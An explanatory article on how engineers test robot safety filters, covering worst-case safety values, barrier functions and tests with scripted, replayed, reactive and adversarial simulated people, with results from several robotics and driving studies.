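# Testing robot safety filters with simulated people and with real participants

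## What is a safety filter, and what would a test of one have to show?

A safety filter is a layer of a robot's control software that checks the robot's planned actions and overrides any that could lead to harm. Engineers have put such filters on cars, drones, walking robots and aircraft. Other names for them include "run time assurance" in aerospace and "shield" in machine learning. Interest has grown as more robots run on learned programs, which often behave well but which nobody can prove safe. A filter is appealing because it is small enough for engineers to check, even when the program it overrides is not. Judging whether a filter is worthwhile depends partly on tests, which are harder to run when people stand near the robot or hold its controls. The filter exists to protect these people, but their behavior is also what its designers can least predict.

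### An arm and a person at one table

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built a filter for a six-jointed robot arm mounted on a worktable where a person repeats some manual job. This setting makes a good running example. The task policy proposes the arm's movements, and it may be a conventional controller, a learned program or a human operator. Thumm and Althoff used a program that had learned by trial and error, guided by rewards. It might issue a new target five times a second, while the filter beneath it runs about 250 checks a second.

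*The Safety Filter*, a standard review by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), divides every such filter into a monitor, an intervention rule and a fallback. At the table, the fallback is braking to a full stop along the path the arm is already following. Before each short movement, the monitor checks whether the arm could still brake in time afterwards. It computes everywhere the person's body could reach before the arm stops and everywhere the arm would sweep while stopping, and looks for an overlap. If there is no overlap, the intervention rule lets the proposed movement go ahead. If there is one, the arm carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check. Because the arm starts at rest and never moves without a checked stop available, safety carries over from each cycle to the next. The filter has to keep the fallback available but may never need to use it.

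An intervention is any moment when the filter changes the proposed action. A violation is an event that breaks the stated safety requirement, and an intervention doesn't necessarily mean that one was about to happen. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, trace many needless interventions to designs in which the monitor checks whether the fallback would be safe, rather than whether the task policy would be. For example, the learned task policy may be about to steer the arm around a person's elbow when braking would carry it straight on. The filter then intervenes, although nothing would have gone wrong without it.

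### Putting numbers on safety

The mathematics starts from a failure set F, which holds every state that counts as a safety failure. A state x is a list of numbers describing the scene at one instant, such as the position and speed of the arm and the position of the person. A margin function g(x) measures how far the scene is from failure and turns negative inside the failure set:

F = {x : g(x) < 0}

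If the arm's gripper must stay at least 10 cm from the person's hand, the margin g is the gap between them minus 10 cm. A gap of 35 cm gives a margin of 25 cm.

The margin alone is a poor guide, because it ignores momentum. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, and it is going to. What the filter needs is a quantity that looks ahead, and this is the safety value V:

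V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x,u)) }

Here u is an action and f(x,u) is the state one time step after the robot takes it. The equation sets V(x) to the smaller of the current margin and the best value any action can achieve at the next step. Because the same rule applies at every later step, V(x) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as it can from now on. The robot can therefore avoid failure if and only if V(x) is zero or more.

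The arm example first assumes that the person's hand stays still while the gripper moves straight at it at 1 m/s. The software works in steps of 0.1 s, braking reduces the speed by at most 0.5 m/s per step, and each change of speed takes effect at the end of its step. An arm that starts braking now therefore travels 10 cm in the first step and 5 cm in the second, stopping after 15 cm. At a gap of 35 cm, the margin is 25 cm. Stopping uses 15 cm of that margin, so V is 10 cm.

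### Braking late or braking early

The simplest filter leaves the task policy alone while V is positive and switches to the fallback when V reaches zero. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) calls this a last-resort filter. When the gap is 35 cm, V is 10 cm, so the filter lets the task policy continue at 1 m/s. One step later, the gap is 25 cm and V is zero, so the filter switches to the fallback. The arm brakes as hard as it can and stops exactly 10 cm from the hand.

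A control barrier function filter acts sooner and more gently. It uses a function h that is non-negative on a set of safe states, and it limits how quickly h may fall:

h(next state) − h(x) ≥ −αh(x), with α above 0 and at most 1

Among the actions that meet this condition, the filter picks the one nearest to the proposed action. Oh and colleagues prove that the safety value can itself serve as h, so this example uses h = V and α = 0.5. At the same 35 cm gap, h is 10 cm and may fall by at most half in one step. The gap will be 25 cm after the step whatever the arm does, which leaves a margin of 15 cm. To keep h at 5 cm, the arm must then be slow enough to stop within 10 cm. At 0.75 m/s it can, covering 7.5 cm in one step and 2.5 cm in the next. The filter therefore slows the arm to 0.75 m/s, using half the available braking, while the switching filter does nothing at this distance.

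If the program goes on asking for 1 m/s, the two filters run like this:

| Time (s) | Switching: gap (cm) | Switching: speed (m/s) | Switching: V (cm) | Barrier: gap (cm) | Barrier: speed (m/s) | Barrier: V (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 35 | 1.00 | 10 | 35 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 1.00 | 0 | 25 | 0.75 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 0.50 | 0 | 17.5 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 0.125 | 1.25 |

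The number α sets how cautious the filter is. In that first step, the barrier filter would have allowed the full 1 m/s with α = 1 but cut the speed to 0.55 m/s with α = 0.1.

When software applies the switching rule in steps, the filter can intervene too late. Had the arm started from a gap of 30 cm, V would have been 5 cm at one check and −5 cm at the next. Hsu and colleagues therefore apply the rule to the state that the proposed action would lead to, and let the action through only if V is still non-negative there. A task policy that keeps pushing towards the limit also makes a switching filter switch on and off repeatedly, which engineers call chattering.

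Calculating V exactly becomes impractical as the state grows, because the computation required rises exponentially with the number of variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. A robot with six joints already has twelve, a position and a speed for each joint, without counting any for the person. Working filters therefore settle for a smaller safe set, check one braking manoeuvre at a time as Thumm and Althoff do, or learn an approximation. Oh and colleagues trained a neural network for more than three weeks to estimate the safety value for a racing simulator, and they did not formally prove the learned function correct. When a safe set is proven, a tester mainly needs to check that the software implements it properly. A test of a learned filter must also look for errors in the value itself, which may be wrong in states nobody has checked.

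### A guarantee with conditions

Hsu and colleagues prove a general theorem about filters of this kind. If the robot starts in a state where the fallback passes the monitor's check, the filtered robot never enters the failure set, whatever the task policy proposes. That is a strong result, and its conditions sit in the definitions. The function f has to describe the real robot, up to a disturbance d that stays within a stated set. The disturbance stands for everything the model leaves open: wind, wear, sensing error and, at the worktable, the person. The safety value then takes a worst-case form:

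V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x,u,d)) }

The filter's safety check assumes that the robot takes its best action and the person makes whatever movement is worst for it. Without a limit on how fast the person can move, the arm could never leave its rest position, because a hand might reach it instantly from across the room. Designers therefore assume limits on human movement. Thumm and Althoff follow an industrial standard in assuming that no joint of the human body moves faster than 2 m/s. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024), which describes a later filter from the same group, gives 1.6 m/s as an example of such a limit. No robot can stop a person from walking into it, so the earlier design uses speed and separation monitoring, which treats a fully stopped arm as safe and requires only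 that the arm has stopped before the person can reach it.

Now let the hand in the example move. Braking takes 0.2 s, in which a hand at 1.6 m/s covers 32 cm and the arm covers its 15 cm. To come to rest 10 cm from the hand, the arm must start braking at a gap of 57 cm, where 25 cm was enough before. If the cameras may misplace the hand by 5 cm and their readings are 0.1 s old, add 5 cm and another 16 cm, and the figure is 78 cm. (Real systems can do better than this toy. Thumm and colleagues put the working distance for some filters of this type at about 20 cm.)

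A robot can violate its safety requirement without a software malfunction. Suppose the filter brakes when the hand is 57 cm away. If the hand approaches at 2 m/s, the arm stops 2 cm from it, which violates the 10 cm requirement but hurts nobody. If the hand approaches at 3 m/s, it hits the gripper during the second braking step, while the arm is still moving at 0.5 m/s.

In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) ran this kind of experiment by varying tyre friction instead of human behaviour. They put barrier filters on a simulated racing car, built the filters for a friction coefficient of 1.05, and then lowered the friction to 0.6 without updating the filters. Each version drove 60 laps per condition. At the assumed friction, the unfiltered car crashed in 45 laps and the filtered cars in none. At the lower friction, a permissive filter (α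 = 0.55) crashed in 10 laps, while a cautious one (α = 0.08) still finished all 60. The cautious filter's certificate applied only at the assumed friction, and on the slippery track the filter had only a wide margin to rely on. Because it had no crashes in either condition, a tester could not tell from the crash count whether the certificate still held.

Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* that the guarantee also depends on someone having identified the harmful states correctly. If the designer of the table filter considered the gripper but forgot the knife it sometimes holds, the proof would still be valid, but it wouldn't cover harm from the knife.

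### Beside the robot or at the controls

In this mathematics, a bystander or co-worker is part of the disturbance, so the guarantee holds only while that person's movements stay within the assumed limits. An operator, whose commands the filter checks, is the task policy, and the theorem holds for every task policy.

Hobbs and colleagues recount a case from May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system, which needed no theory of how pilots behave, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) let a person drive a miniature car by remote control while a filter kept it on the track.

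An operator's behaviour threatens the filter's guarantee much less than a co-worker's does. But operators may resent a machine that keeps changing their commands, so a test with them has to examine how they feel about the changes and what they do in response. A test with co-workers has to examine how people move around the robot.

Some schemes distinguish more roles. *HABIT* (2026), a dataset for training and evaluating robots that work around people, has three human roles, including a collaborator who shares the activity and a supervisor who points to where things should go. The supervisor's pointing is an instruction to the task policy, but the supervisor's arm is still within the robot's reach, so the supervisor counts as a co-worker for the filter. One person can also fill both roles at once, such as by steering a robot arm while sitting at the same table.

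### Six claims that a test might support

"We tested the filter with people and it was safe" can mean several things, which need different evidence. There are at least six:

1. The filter works as designed when its assumptions hold.
2. Real people stay within those assumptions.
3. Violations in use are rare.
4. A contact that does happen is harmless.
5. The task still gets done.
6. People respond acceptably.

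Verification means checking that a filter works as designed, or as Hobbs and colleagues put it, "Did we build the system right?" Proofs provide part of the answer, but software has bugs, solvers run out of time and learned values have gaps. A fair test changes only the filter. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) does this with 36 paired simulation runs, covering every combination of three layouts, three inputs and four methods, with identical inputs and starting states across the methods.

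Whether people stay within the assumptions is a separate question about how fast and where their hands move at a worktable. The answer does not depend on the filter's code, but it can change once the robot arrives. A co-worker who has learned that the arm always stops may begin to reach across it.

Rarity and harmlessness need to be considered together, because risk depends on both how often harm happens and how bad it is. Hess and colleagues describe the risk calculation that underlies the industrial safety standards. It multiplies the rate of hazardous behaviour, the chance that such behaviour leads to a critical event, the chance that no person or system can then control the event, and the chance that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm. A safety filter reduces the third factor, in theory to zero, though Hess and colleagues call this an idealisation because real models and sensors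 are imperfect. A claim that violations are rare also needs a figure for exposure, the time or number of encounters in which a violation could have happened. Hobbs and colleagues cite a strict standard from commercial aviation, where the threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure is one in a billion flight hours.

Harmlessness matters most for filters that allow contact. Under power and force limiting, the robot may be moving when it touches a person, as long as the force, pressure or energy stays below set limits. For the filter of Thumm and colleagues, brushing a sleeve slowly enough with the gripper is not a failure, but trapping a hand against the table at the same speed may be. A tester would therefore learn very little about such a filter by counting contacts.

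A test should also show whether the robot can still do its job with the filter on. An arm that never moves won't hit anyone, but Hsu and colleagues note that customers may return it. Milder versions of this problem are common. *SAGE* (2026) reports that, in a simulated transport task, adding a barrier filter to a learned policy cut collisions from 127.5 to 1.9 steps per thousand. It also cut task success from 67.3% to 59.3%, a loss that the collision figures alone would have hidden. With new training methods and the filter still in place, success rose to 71.0% and collisions fell to 0.5 steps per thousand, so the loss was avoidable.

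Even an effective filter gives no protection if people switch it off. Oh and colleagues mention lane-keeping systems that prevent lane departures but bounce the car between the markings, so some drivers lose confidence in them and switch them off. For their own filter, they measured how much it changed each driver's input and how jerkily the car moved, and asked drivers how much control they felt they had.

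### The kinds of test

Tests differ in how much of the person and how much of the robot is real. Those that need the fewest resources run entirely in simulation. A scripted human follows a fixed program or path whatever the robot does. A replayed human repeats motion recorded from a real person, as in Thumm and Althoff's evaluation of the table filter. A reactive human responds to the robot's actions. An adversarial human moves in ways that an algorithm has optimised to cause a violation.

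In human-in-the-loop simulation, a real person acts in a simulated world through controls or a headset. For example, Oh and colleagues had 83 participants drive a racing simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. A stand-in test keeps the real person but replaces the full-scale hazard with a milder one, such as Tearle and colleagues' miniature car. Contact tests press or drive the robot against an instrument that replaces a body part, and record the force or energy.

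Finally, real people can work beside a real robot or control one. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* includes a test in which a human-controlled humanoid holds a tool in front of two wall-mounted safety switches. In each of 12 rounds, an operator deliberately steers the tool towards the wrong switch until the filter stops it from going further.

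## How are people simulated, and what can such a test show?

A simulated co-worker consists of a body model, which gives the positions of the head, arms and hands, and a rule that moves the body from one moment to the next. The rule determines what a test can find. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026), a paper about using human models to train robots, distinguishes open-loop models, whose actions don't depend on the robot, from interactive models, which adapt to it. Scripted and replayed people are open-loop, reactive people are interactive, and adversarial people can be either.

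### Scripted people

A programmer scripts a simulated person by specifying what the person will do and when. *HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does this for 37 tabletop tasks, such as stacking bowls while somebody works nearby. Its simulated people replay motion-captured clips of walking, reaching or opening a drawer, and the script sets which clip plays and when. Some motions start at a random moment early in the task. Others start when the robot's gripper gets close to a critical step, so that the person picks up an object just as the robot needs it. Once a motion starts, the person does not adapt to the robot.

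A script lets the tester put a simulated person exactly where trouble is likely, 100 times per task. Zhou and colleagues tested task policies rather than filters, and counted any collision with the person as a failed run. The most successful of four learned policies, a large pretrained model called π0, completed 19% of runs and hit the person in 20.7%. A smaller program called ACT completed 10% and hit the person in 10.2%. They also tested two hand-built controllers that used the same grasps and motion planner. The controller with full information about the person completed 99% of runs without a collision, which shows that the tasks were feasible. The controller without that information hit the person in 29.9% of runs.

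A scripted person is limited to what the programmer thought of. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* notes that hand-crafted models often miss the variety and randomness of real behaviour. If the programmer never imagined a worker lunging across the table to catch a falling screw, no run will include it. Zhou and colleagues state that simulated safety is not evidence of safe deployment.

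Having software write the scripts can add variety. *HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write "scenario scripts". Each step in a script specifies the person's role, the goal, the timing and order of events, the range of human movements and the conditions for success. A second program turned the movement descriptions into moving skeletons. The simulated person is an Instructor, who points or demonstrates; a Collaborator, who hands over objects or handles them jointly with the robot; or an Intruder, who disrupts the work.

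Liu and colleagues kept 786 of 2,000 generated trajectories. Automatic checks removed those in which a body passed through an object, the scene reached an impossible state or a hand missed its target region, and the researchers then inspected the rest by eye. A benchmark needs this kind of cleaning, but it may also remove real hazards. For example, a safety filter should be tested with a worker who fumbles and misses the part, and a rule against missed targets could exclude that case.

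Liu and colleagues then ran three learned policies on 13 tasks, with ten unseen trajectories for each task. The best collaboration success rate was 0.533 with Instructors and 0.500 with Collaborators. With Intruders, all three policies scored 0.10. The policies performed the steps in the right order every time, but often carried on with the original plan after the person had interfered. The Intruder's movements followed the same schedule for every policy, which makes the comparison fair but means that the Intruder never responded to the robot.

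A run could fail because the robot didn't recover the task, even if it touched nobody, and the policies ran without a separate safety filter. The 0.10 therefore doesn't mean that the robot is dangerous nine times in ten. Liu and colleagues warn against treating HRIBench as a real-world safety evaluation. Their simulated people can't reproduce the full variability of real ones, and the software estimates contact from hand labels and closeness to objects instead of simulating it in physical detail.

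### Replayed people

Recording a real person guarantees that the movements are humanly possible. *Human-Robot Gym*, an earlier benchmark (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024), uses motion-capture recordings made for its eight tasks, with 8 to 15 per task. Each run plays one at random, with small changes to the person's starting position and direction. The benchmark's built-in safety filter is a version of the worktable filter from 2022, now called SaRA shield, and runs 25 checks for every action of the learned program. In six of the tasks, the filter stops the arm before contact. The two handover tasks require contact, so the filter first slows the arm to 5 mm/s.

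A recording has an awkward moment whenever the person has to wait for the robot. If the playback freezes, the person turns into a statue, and if it loops, the person jumps. Thumm and colleagues solve this in *Human-Robot Gym* by letting the playback time wobble:

playback time = t_I + Σ υᵢ sin(ωᵢ(t − t_I))

Here t_I is the moment the waiting starts, and the υᵢ and ωᵢ are random sizes and speeds. A short stretch of the recording plays back and forth, so the person appears to sway while waiting for the robot to act, for example by handing over the object. The recording then continues.

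Apart from such triggers, a replayed person does not react to the robot, so the typical error is that they walk into a robot a real person would have avoided. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of error for automated driving in *ReactSim-Bench*. They took recorded traffic scenes, gave the self-driving car a different but feasible path, and left all the other vehicles on their recorded ones. The replayed vehicles collided with the car in 83.46% of 2,636 scenes. The researchers chose scenes in which the new path would create a conflict that the other drivers could reasonably avoid, so the figure does not estimate how often replay misleads in general. It does show how badly replay can fail once the robot departs from what the recorded people saw.

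Replay can also make a robot look safer than it is. A worker might flinch into the path of a fast arm, but a recording made beside a slow, predictable one won't include that movement.

How much it matters that a replayed worker doesn't react to the robot depends on the claim being tested. The worktable filter treats a stopped arm as safe, so a replayed worker walking into one does not count as a violation. But if a moving arm hits a replayed worker who stayed below the assumed speed, the guarantee has failed, even if the worker seems oblivious to the arm. The same collision would be poor evidence of how often violations happen in use, because a real worker might have stepped back.

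### Reactive people

A reactive person moves by a rule that takes the robot's position as an input. A common rule in research on robots that move through crowds is ORCA, a collision-avoidance method in which each walker picks the collision-free velocity closest to its preferred velocity. *Ratatouille* (2025), a study of learned robot navigation, used two "regular" ORCA pedestrians for every "aggressive" one. The aggressive pedestrians represent people who are looking at their phones or deliberately challenging the robot, and they are set to keep a much smaller gap.

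A typical error in these simulations is to make pedestrians too polite. If they always step aside, the robot can drive badly and never hit anyone. Adding aggressive walkers helps, but the size of their gap and the two-to-one ratio are assumptions about people that affect the results.

A reactive model can also learn from data. Zhang and colleagues ran six learned models of traffic on the same scenes where replay had failed, and counted only collisions in which the simulated driver was at fault. Replay produced 0.98 such collisions per scene, four of the learned models produced about 0.14, and the worst produced 0.62. The researchers had picked conflicts that a reasonable driver could avoid, so even the best models still caused about one avoidable crash for every seven scenes. In a test of a safety filter, such crashes would count against the filter unless somebody checked who was at fault.

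A model that closely matches recorded behaviour may still react badly, because the recordings mostly show what people do when nothing surprising happens. When the learned model SMART controlled every vehicle, including the self-driving car, the vehicles stayed within 0.80 m of their recorded positions on average and there were 0.0125 at-fault collisions per scene. When the car followed a path that SMART did not control, there were 0.1419 per scene, about eleven times as many. Of two other models, MTR deviated further from the recordings than CTG (2.55 m against 1.94 m) but had less than a quarter as many collisions when the car followed a path that the model did not control.

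### Adversarial people

Safety standards for industrial robots require a hazard analysis to consider workers' mistakes as well as the intended workflow. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, show how many behaviours are possible even when one worker does a simple job. In their example, the worker brings parts to a robot arm and a driverless cart takes the finished ones away. The worker has four possible actions (walk, pick up, wait, put down), and one cycle has six steps, which gives 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences. The worker's walking speed and the two coordinates of the place where they put the part down can also vary. Allowing just five values for each of these three parameters gives 4,096 × 5³ = 512,000 possible behaviours.

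Huck and colleagues cut this down in stages. They discard impossible sequences, such as putting down a part that the worker never picked up. If too many remain, they start with small mistakes, measured by the number of steps that someone would have to add, omit, replace or swap to get from the intended sequence to the mistaken one. Then they let a risk score r guide the search:

- r = 0 if the robot is moving slower than a critical speed, typically 250 mm/s
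- r = e^(−d) if it is faster and still a distance d from the worker
- r = F/F_max + 1 if it is faster and touching the worker, where F is the collision force and F_max the limit for that part of the body

The score rises as a simulated run gets closer to a dangerous collision, so an optimiser can adjust the walking speed or the position of the part to increase it. With d in metres, a fast robot passing 1 m from the worker scores 0.37, and one passing at 10 cm scores 0.90. Any contact at speed scores more than any near miss, and harder contacts score more than softer ones.

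Other versions build the worker's behaviour one action at a time. *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (2020) and *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) both use Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of actions and focuses on those that have scored well so far. Here, more dangerous sequences score higher. The 2021 paper uses this search to look for systematic faults in the design, configuration or programming of a robot cell. For example, if a floor sensor leaves a gap beside the machine, the search may find a sequence of steps that leads through the gap, even if nobody suspected the sensor.

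Adversarial simulated people may do things that no real worker would ever do, so the share of runs that end badly is not an estimate of how often accidents will happen. They can also be too weak to test the filter hard, because the optimiser that chooses their actions may stop early or may have trained against a different robot.

### One car and four simulated pedestrians

*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on how much the choice of simulated person matters. In its simulation, a self-driving car approaches someone crossing the road, who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. A pedestrian can cross at up to 2 m/s in either direction, and a Segway rider at up to 8 m/s in one direction. Always guarding against a Segway rider makes the car very slow, but the car will sometimes be wrong if it assumes the person is a pedestrian.

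The Deception Game policy keeps a running probability for each type of person. When a type's probability drops below a threshold, the car stops guarding against movements that only that type could make, and it starts again if the probability recovers. So the assumed human limits change as the car learns. Leaving out a term for reaching the destination, the safety value is the worst-case one from the worktable with the car's belief b added to the state:

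V(x,b) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d in D(b) of V(next x, next b) }

D(b) is the set of movements that the car still treats as possible. The guarantee assumes that the person never makes a movement that only a discounted type could make, which Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis. Within that limit, the person may be as devious as possible, including by hiding their type. In one run, the simulated person switched between pedestrian-like and Segway-like movements for more than four seconds. The car then turned left, and the person responded with a movement that revealed them to be a pedestrian. The car passed safely on the other side.

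This policy drives the car itself rather than supervising another program. Hu and colleagues note that it can serve as a fallback, so the experiments test the part of a filter that takes over in an emergency. The researchers compared the policy with three alternatives. An optimistic policy guards only against the most probable type. A contingency policy ignores types below the threshold and guards against the rest. A robust policy guards against everything at all times and is equivalent to the best possible control barrier function.

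The researchers began with a simplified problem in which the person moves along a straight line, because a computer can solve that version to high accuracy. They tested each policy on the same 1,000 randomised scenarios. The car ignored types with a probability below 20%. While the inference hypothesis held, meaning that the person did not act like an ignored type, the Deception Game policy never failed and took 4.73 seconds on average to get through. The robust policy also never failed but took 6.27 seconds, while the optimistic policy took 4.49 seconds and failed in 11% of trials. The researchers then broke the hypothesis by letting the person act like types with a probability as low as 5%. The Deception Game policy now failed in 3.3% of trials, and the robust policy still never failed.

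In the full problem, the person moves freely and may be heading for any of nine destinations. The state has 18 dimensions, too many for an exact solution, so the researchers trained approximate policies by reinforcement learning. They ran 1,000 randomised trials with each of four simulated people:

- The noisy walker heads for a randomly chosen destination, with some random deviation.
- The plain adversary has learned to cause a crash with a car that guards against everything, and takes no account of what the car believes.
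- The restricted deceiver has learned to exploit the car's beliefs but always obeys the inference hypothesis.
- The unrestricted deceiver is the same program without that restriction.

The table gives the percentage of trials that failed, meaning that the car hit the person or left the road. The figures in brackets are the percentages of trials that the car did not complete, including failures and trials that exceeded the 10-second time limit.

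| Simulated person | Optimistic | Contingency | Robust | Deception Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy walker | 10.3 (10.3) | 6.0 (14.5) | 5.2 (54.5) | 0.5 (0.7) |
| Plain adversary | 5.2 (5.2) | 1.5 (2.3) | 7.4 (81.2) | 1.0 (1.5) |
| Restricted deceiver | 40.7 (40.7) | 31.2 (39.5) | 22.3 (84.6) | 5.7 (5.9) |
| Unrestricted deceiver | 62.5 (62.5) | 51.3 (53.6) | 8.1 (84.4) | 36.4 (36.4) |

The Deception Game policy has a simulated failure rate of 0.5%, 1%, 5.7% or 36.4%, depending on which human model it is tested with. The car's software was the same in every case. A simulated failure rate therefore describes the controller and the human model together, and it means little if the test report leaves out the human model.

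The simulation gives a failure rate for each kind of pedestrian, but estimating the overall rate on real roads also requires observing real people to learn how common each kind is. If 99 in 100 pedestrians behaved like the noisy walker and 1 in 100 like the unrestricted deceiver, the policy would fail in about 0.86% of encounters (0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 36.4%), and the deceivers would account for over two-fifths of the failures.

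The choice of simulated person also changes which policy looks safest. The Deception Game policy has the fewest failures with the first three. With the unrestricted deceiver, the robust policy has the fewest, failing in 8.1% of trials compared with 36.4% for the Deception Game policy. However, the robust policy gets across in less than a sixth of those trials and usually runs out of time.

Some of the figures also show that the adversaries fell short of the worst case. The plain adversary, which had trained against a different kind of car, caused fewer failures than the noisy walker against both the optimistic and the contingency policies. Lifting a restriction gives an adversary more options, so a perfect one would cause at least as many failures without it. Yet failures of the robust policy fell from 22.3% to 8.1% when the restriction was lifted, so neither figure can be taken as the most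 harm that a person could do.

Hu and colleagues also studied a road junction where the robot used a neural network to predict the path of a human-driven car. A conventional planner, which only replanned from the latest prediction, failed every test against an adversarial driver. When the other car replayed its recorded path instead, the conventional planner passed, as did the Deception Game and robust policies. There were only a few demonstrations, but a tester who had used only the replay would have had no safety reason to prefer any of the three.

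### Identical runs and exact forces

Despite these errors, simulation can do some things that tests with real people can't. For example, it can repeat a run exactly, because simulated pedestrians don't get bored or learn that the robot always stops. *Ratatouille* compares 11 navigation models and points out that real people would inevitably respond differently to the last one than to the first.

Simulation also lets researchers run a baseline with the filter switched off, which would often be too dangerous with a real person. In the 36 paired runs of *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, a simulated humanoid followed scripted operator commands and had to press one button without touching anything else. With no filter, it pressed the button in all nine runs but made forbidden contact in four. With the complete filter, all nine runs were safe. Because the runs were paired,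 only the filter can account for the difference. Without the baseline, readers couldn't tell whether the nine safe runs were due to the filter or to an easy task.

The same experiment shows the value of exact contact data. One cruder version of the filter allowed any part of the robot to touch the target once contact was permitted. With this version, the robot also pressed the button in all nine runs, but in three of them its middle finger pushed on the guard around the button for more than five seconds each time, with peak forces of 8.00, 8.50 and 9.35 newtons. Someone watching might have scored these as clean presses, but the simulator recorded every contact and which part of the hand made it.

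These forces are exact only within the simulator's model of contact, and the simulated filter was given the exact position of everything. The complete filter never froze the arm in simulation, but on the physical robot, which had to estimate the scene from a camera, the filter froze the arm 158 times because it had no acceptable command to send.

### What a violation proves, and what a pass does not

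A filter's guarantee covers every case that meets its conditions, so a single counterexample refutes it, which is why engineers call the deliberate search for a violation "falsification". Successful runs can't prove the guarantee because positions and speeds vary continuously, so the runs never cover every case. Even the 512,000 behaviours in the parts-delivery example came from trying just five values of each quantity.

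A simulated run is a counterexample to the guarantee only if it starts in a state that the monitor accepts, the simulated person stays within the limits the guarantee assumes, the event counts as a violation under the stated definition, and the cause isn't a glitch in the simulator. Testers therefore need to record the person's speed and position as well as any collisions.

The Deception Game results include failures both within the policy's assumption and outside it. In the simplified problem, the 33 failures in 1,000 trials happened after the researchers had broken the assumption. These failures don't contradict the theorem, but they show what can happen when it no longer applies. In the full problem, the car failed in 57 trials against a deceiver who kept to the assumption. If even one of those trials began in a state from which the car could have stayed safe, the learned policy is not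 guaranteed safe. Hu and colleagues say that their theoretical guarantee does not carry over to policies that reinforcement learning has only approximated.

*Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (Ghosh, Sowa and Zhang, 2026) shows that safety filters can pass an easy test and fail a harder one. SPARK is a benchmark for filters meant to keep a humanoid robot from hitting things. In a scene with five obstacles, four of the five filters had no collisions, so that scene alone gave no basis for choosing between those four on safety. With 15 obstacles, all five collided. The barrier filter did best, with 35 time steps in collision, while a filter that repels the robot from obstacles, which had no collisions in the easier scene, had 258. With 30 obstacles, a sliding-mode filter did best, with 96 steps, compared with 106 for the barrier filter and 646 for the repelling one.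 The filters' behaviour also changed when their information about the obstacles was less reliable.

The exact ranking deserves little weight. The obstacles were stationary objects rather than people, the study covers one benchmark task, and there were few full runs because each often took several hours. Three of the five filters had fewer collision steps with 30 obstacles than with 15, which suggests that the layout mattered as well as the number of obstacles.

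It is also unclear whether the collisions violated the filters' guarantees. Some runs repeatedly produced the message "No Solution", meaning that the filter could find no action that satisfied all its constraints. A guarantee that assumes such an action exists does not apply when there is none. Ghosh and colleagues did not measure how often this happened, so their collision counts can't distinguish collisions that violated a guarantee from those that occurred after it had stopped applying. An engineer needs this distinction to decide whether to look for a bug in the software or design a fallback for scenes in which the filter can find no safe action.

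If a determined search finds no violation, that is better evidence of safety than the same number of ordinary runs, because the search tested the cases where failures seemed most likely. But it doesn't give a failure rate. Estimating a rate requires encounters drawn at random from a realistic mix of people, and even then, finding no violations only limits how high the rate could be. If the search does find a fault, the tester has to search again after repairing it, because the repair changes the robot's behaviour and may change which human movements are most dangerous.

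## Do results with simulated people hold for real ones?

The validity gap is the difference between a result with simulated people and the result with real people. Measuring it requires testing the same system with both. *Simulated Humans and Sim2Real Studies* (2025), a textbook chapter, calls the gap between simulation and reality unsolved in human-robot interaction because context and human behaviour are so hard to simulate. The results of the few direct comparisons differ widely. A safety filter on a robot arm slowed the robot by nearly the same amount in both tests. A virtual care robot's success rate fell by two-thirds when it was tested with real people, while a virtual household robot failed up to half its tasks with simulated people and none with real ones.

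### A filter beside recorded people and a live user

The filter is SARA shield, which Thumm and colleagues developed from the worktable design. As in that design, the arm takes each step only if it could still brake safely afterwards. An intended trajectory takes the arm one time step towards the task policy's target, and a failsafe trajectory then brakes it to a stop. The filter checks both together as one monitored trajectory.

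Where the worktable filter ruled out any contact with a moving arm, SARA shield limits the energy of the contact. It works out whether the arm could clamp a body part or whether the person would be free to move away, and compares the arm's kinetic energy with a limit for that body part and type of contact. When a blunt surface hits a hand, the limit is 0.12 joules if the arm could clamp the hand and 0.49 joules if it couldn't. Kinetic energy is ½mv², so an arm that strikes with an effective mass of 4 kg may move at about 0.5 m/s near a free hand but only 0.25 m/s near one that it might clamp. (Thumm and colleagues tested the contact forces separately, with instruments in place of people.)

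The researchers recorded six people doing five tasks beside a robot that stood still, then simulated a moving robot against the 30 recordings to measure how much SARA shield slows the work. With SARA shield, the simulated robot made 92.5 ± 6.2% as much progress as it did without a filter. With a filter based on speed and separation monitoring, which stops the arm before a person can reach it, the robot made 59.2 ± 19.7% as much.

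Nobody in those recordings was reacting to a moving arm, so the researchers ran both filters on a real arm with a user working beside it. In this test, SARA shield kept 93.7 ± 4.9% and the stopping filter kept 55.9 ± 19.2%. Thumm and colleagues conclude that performance does not differ significantly when the user is aware of the robot.

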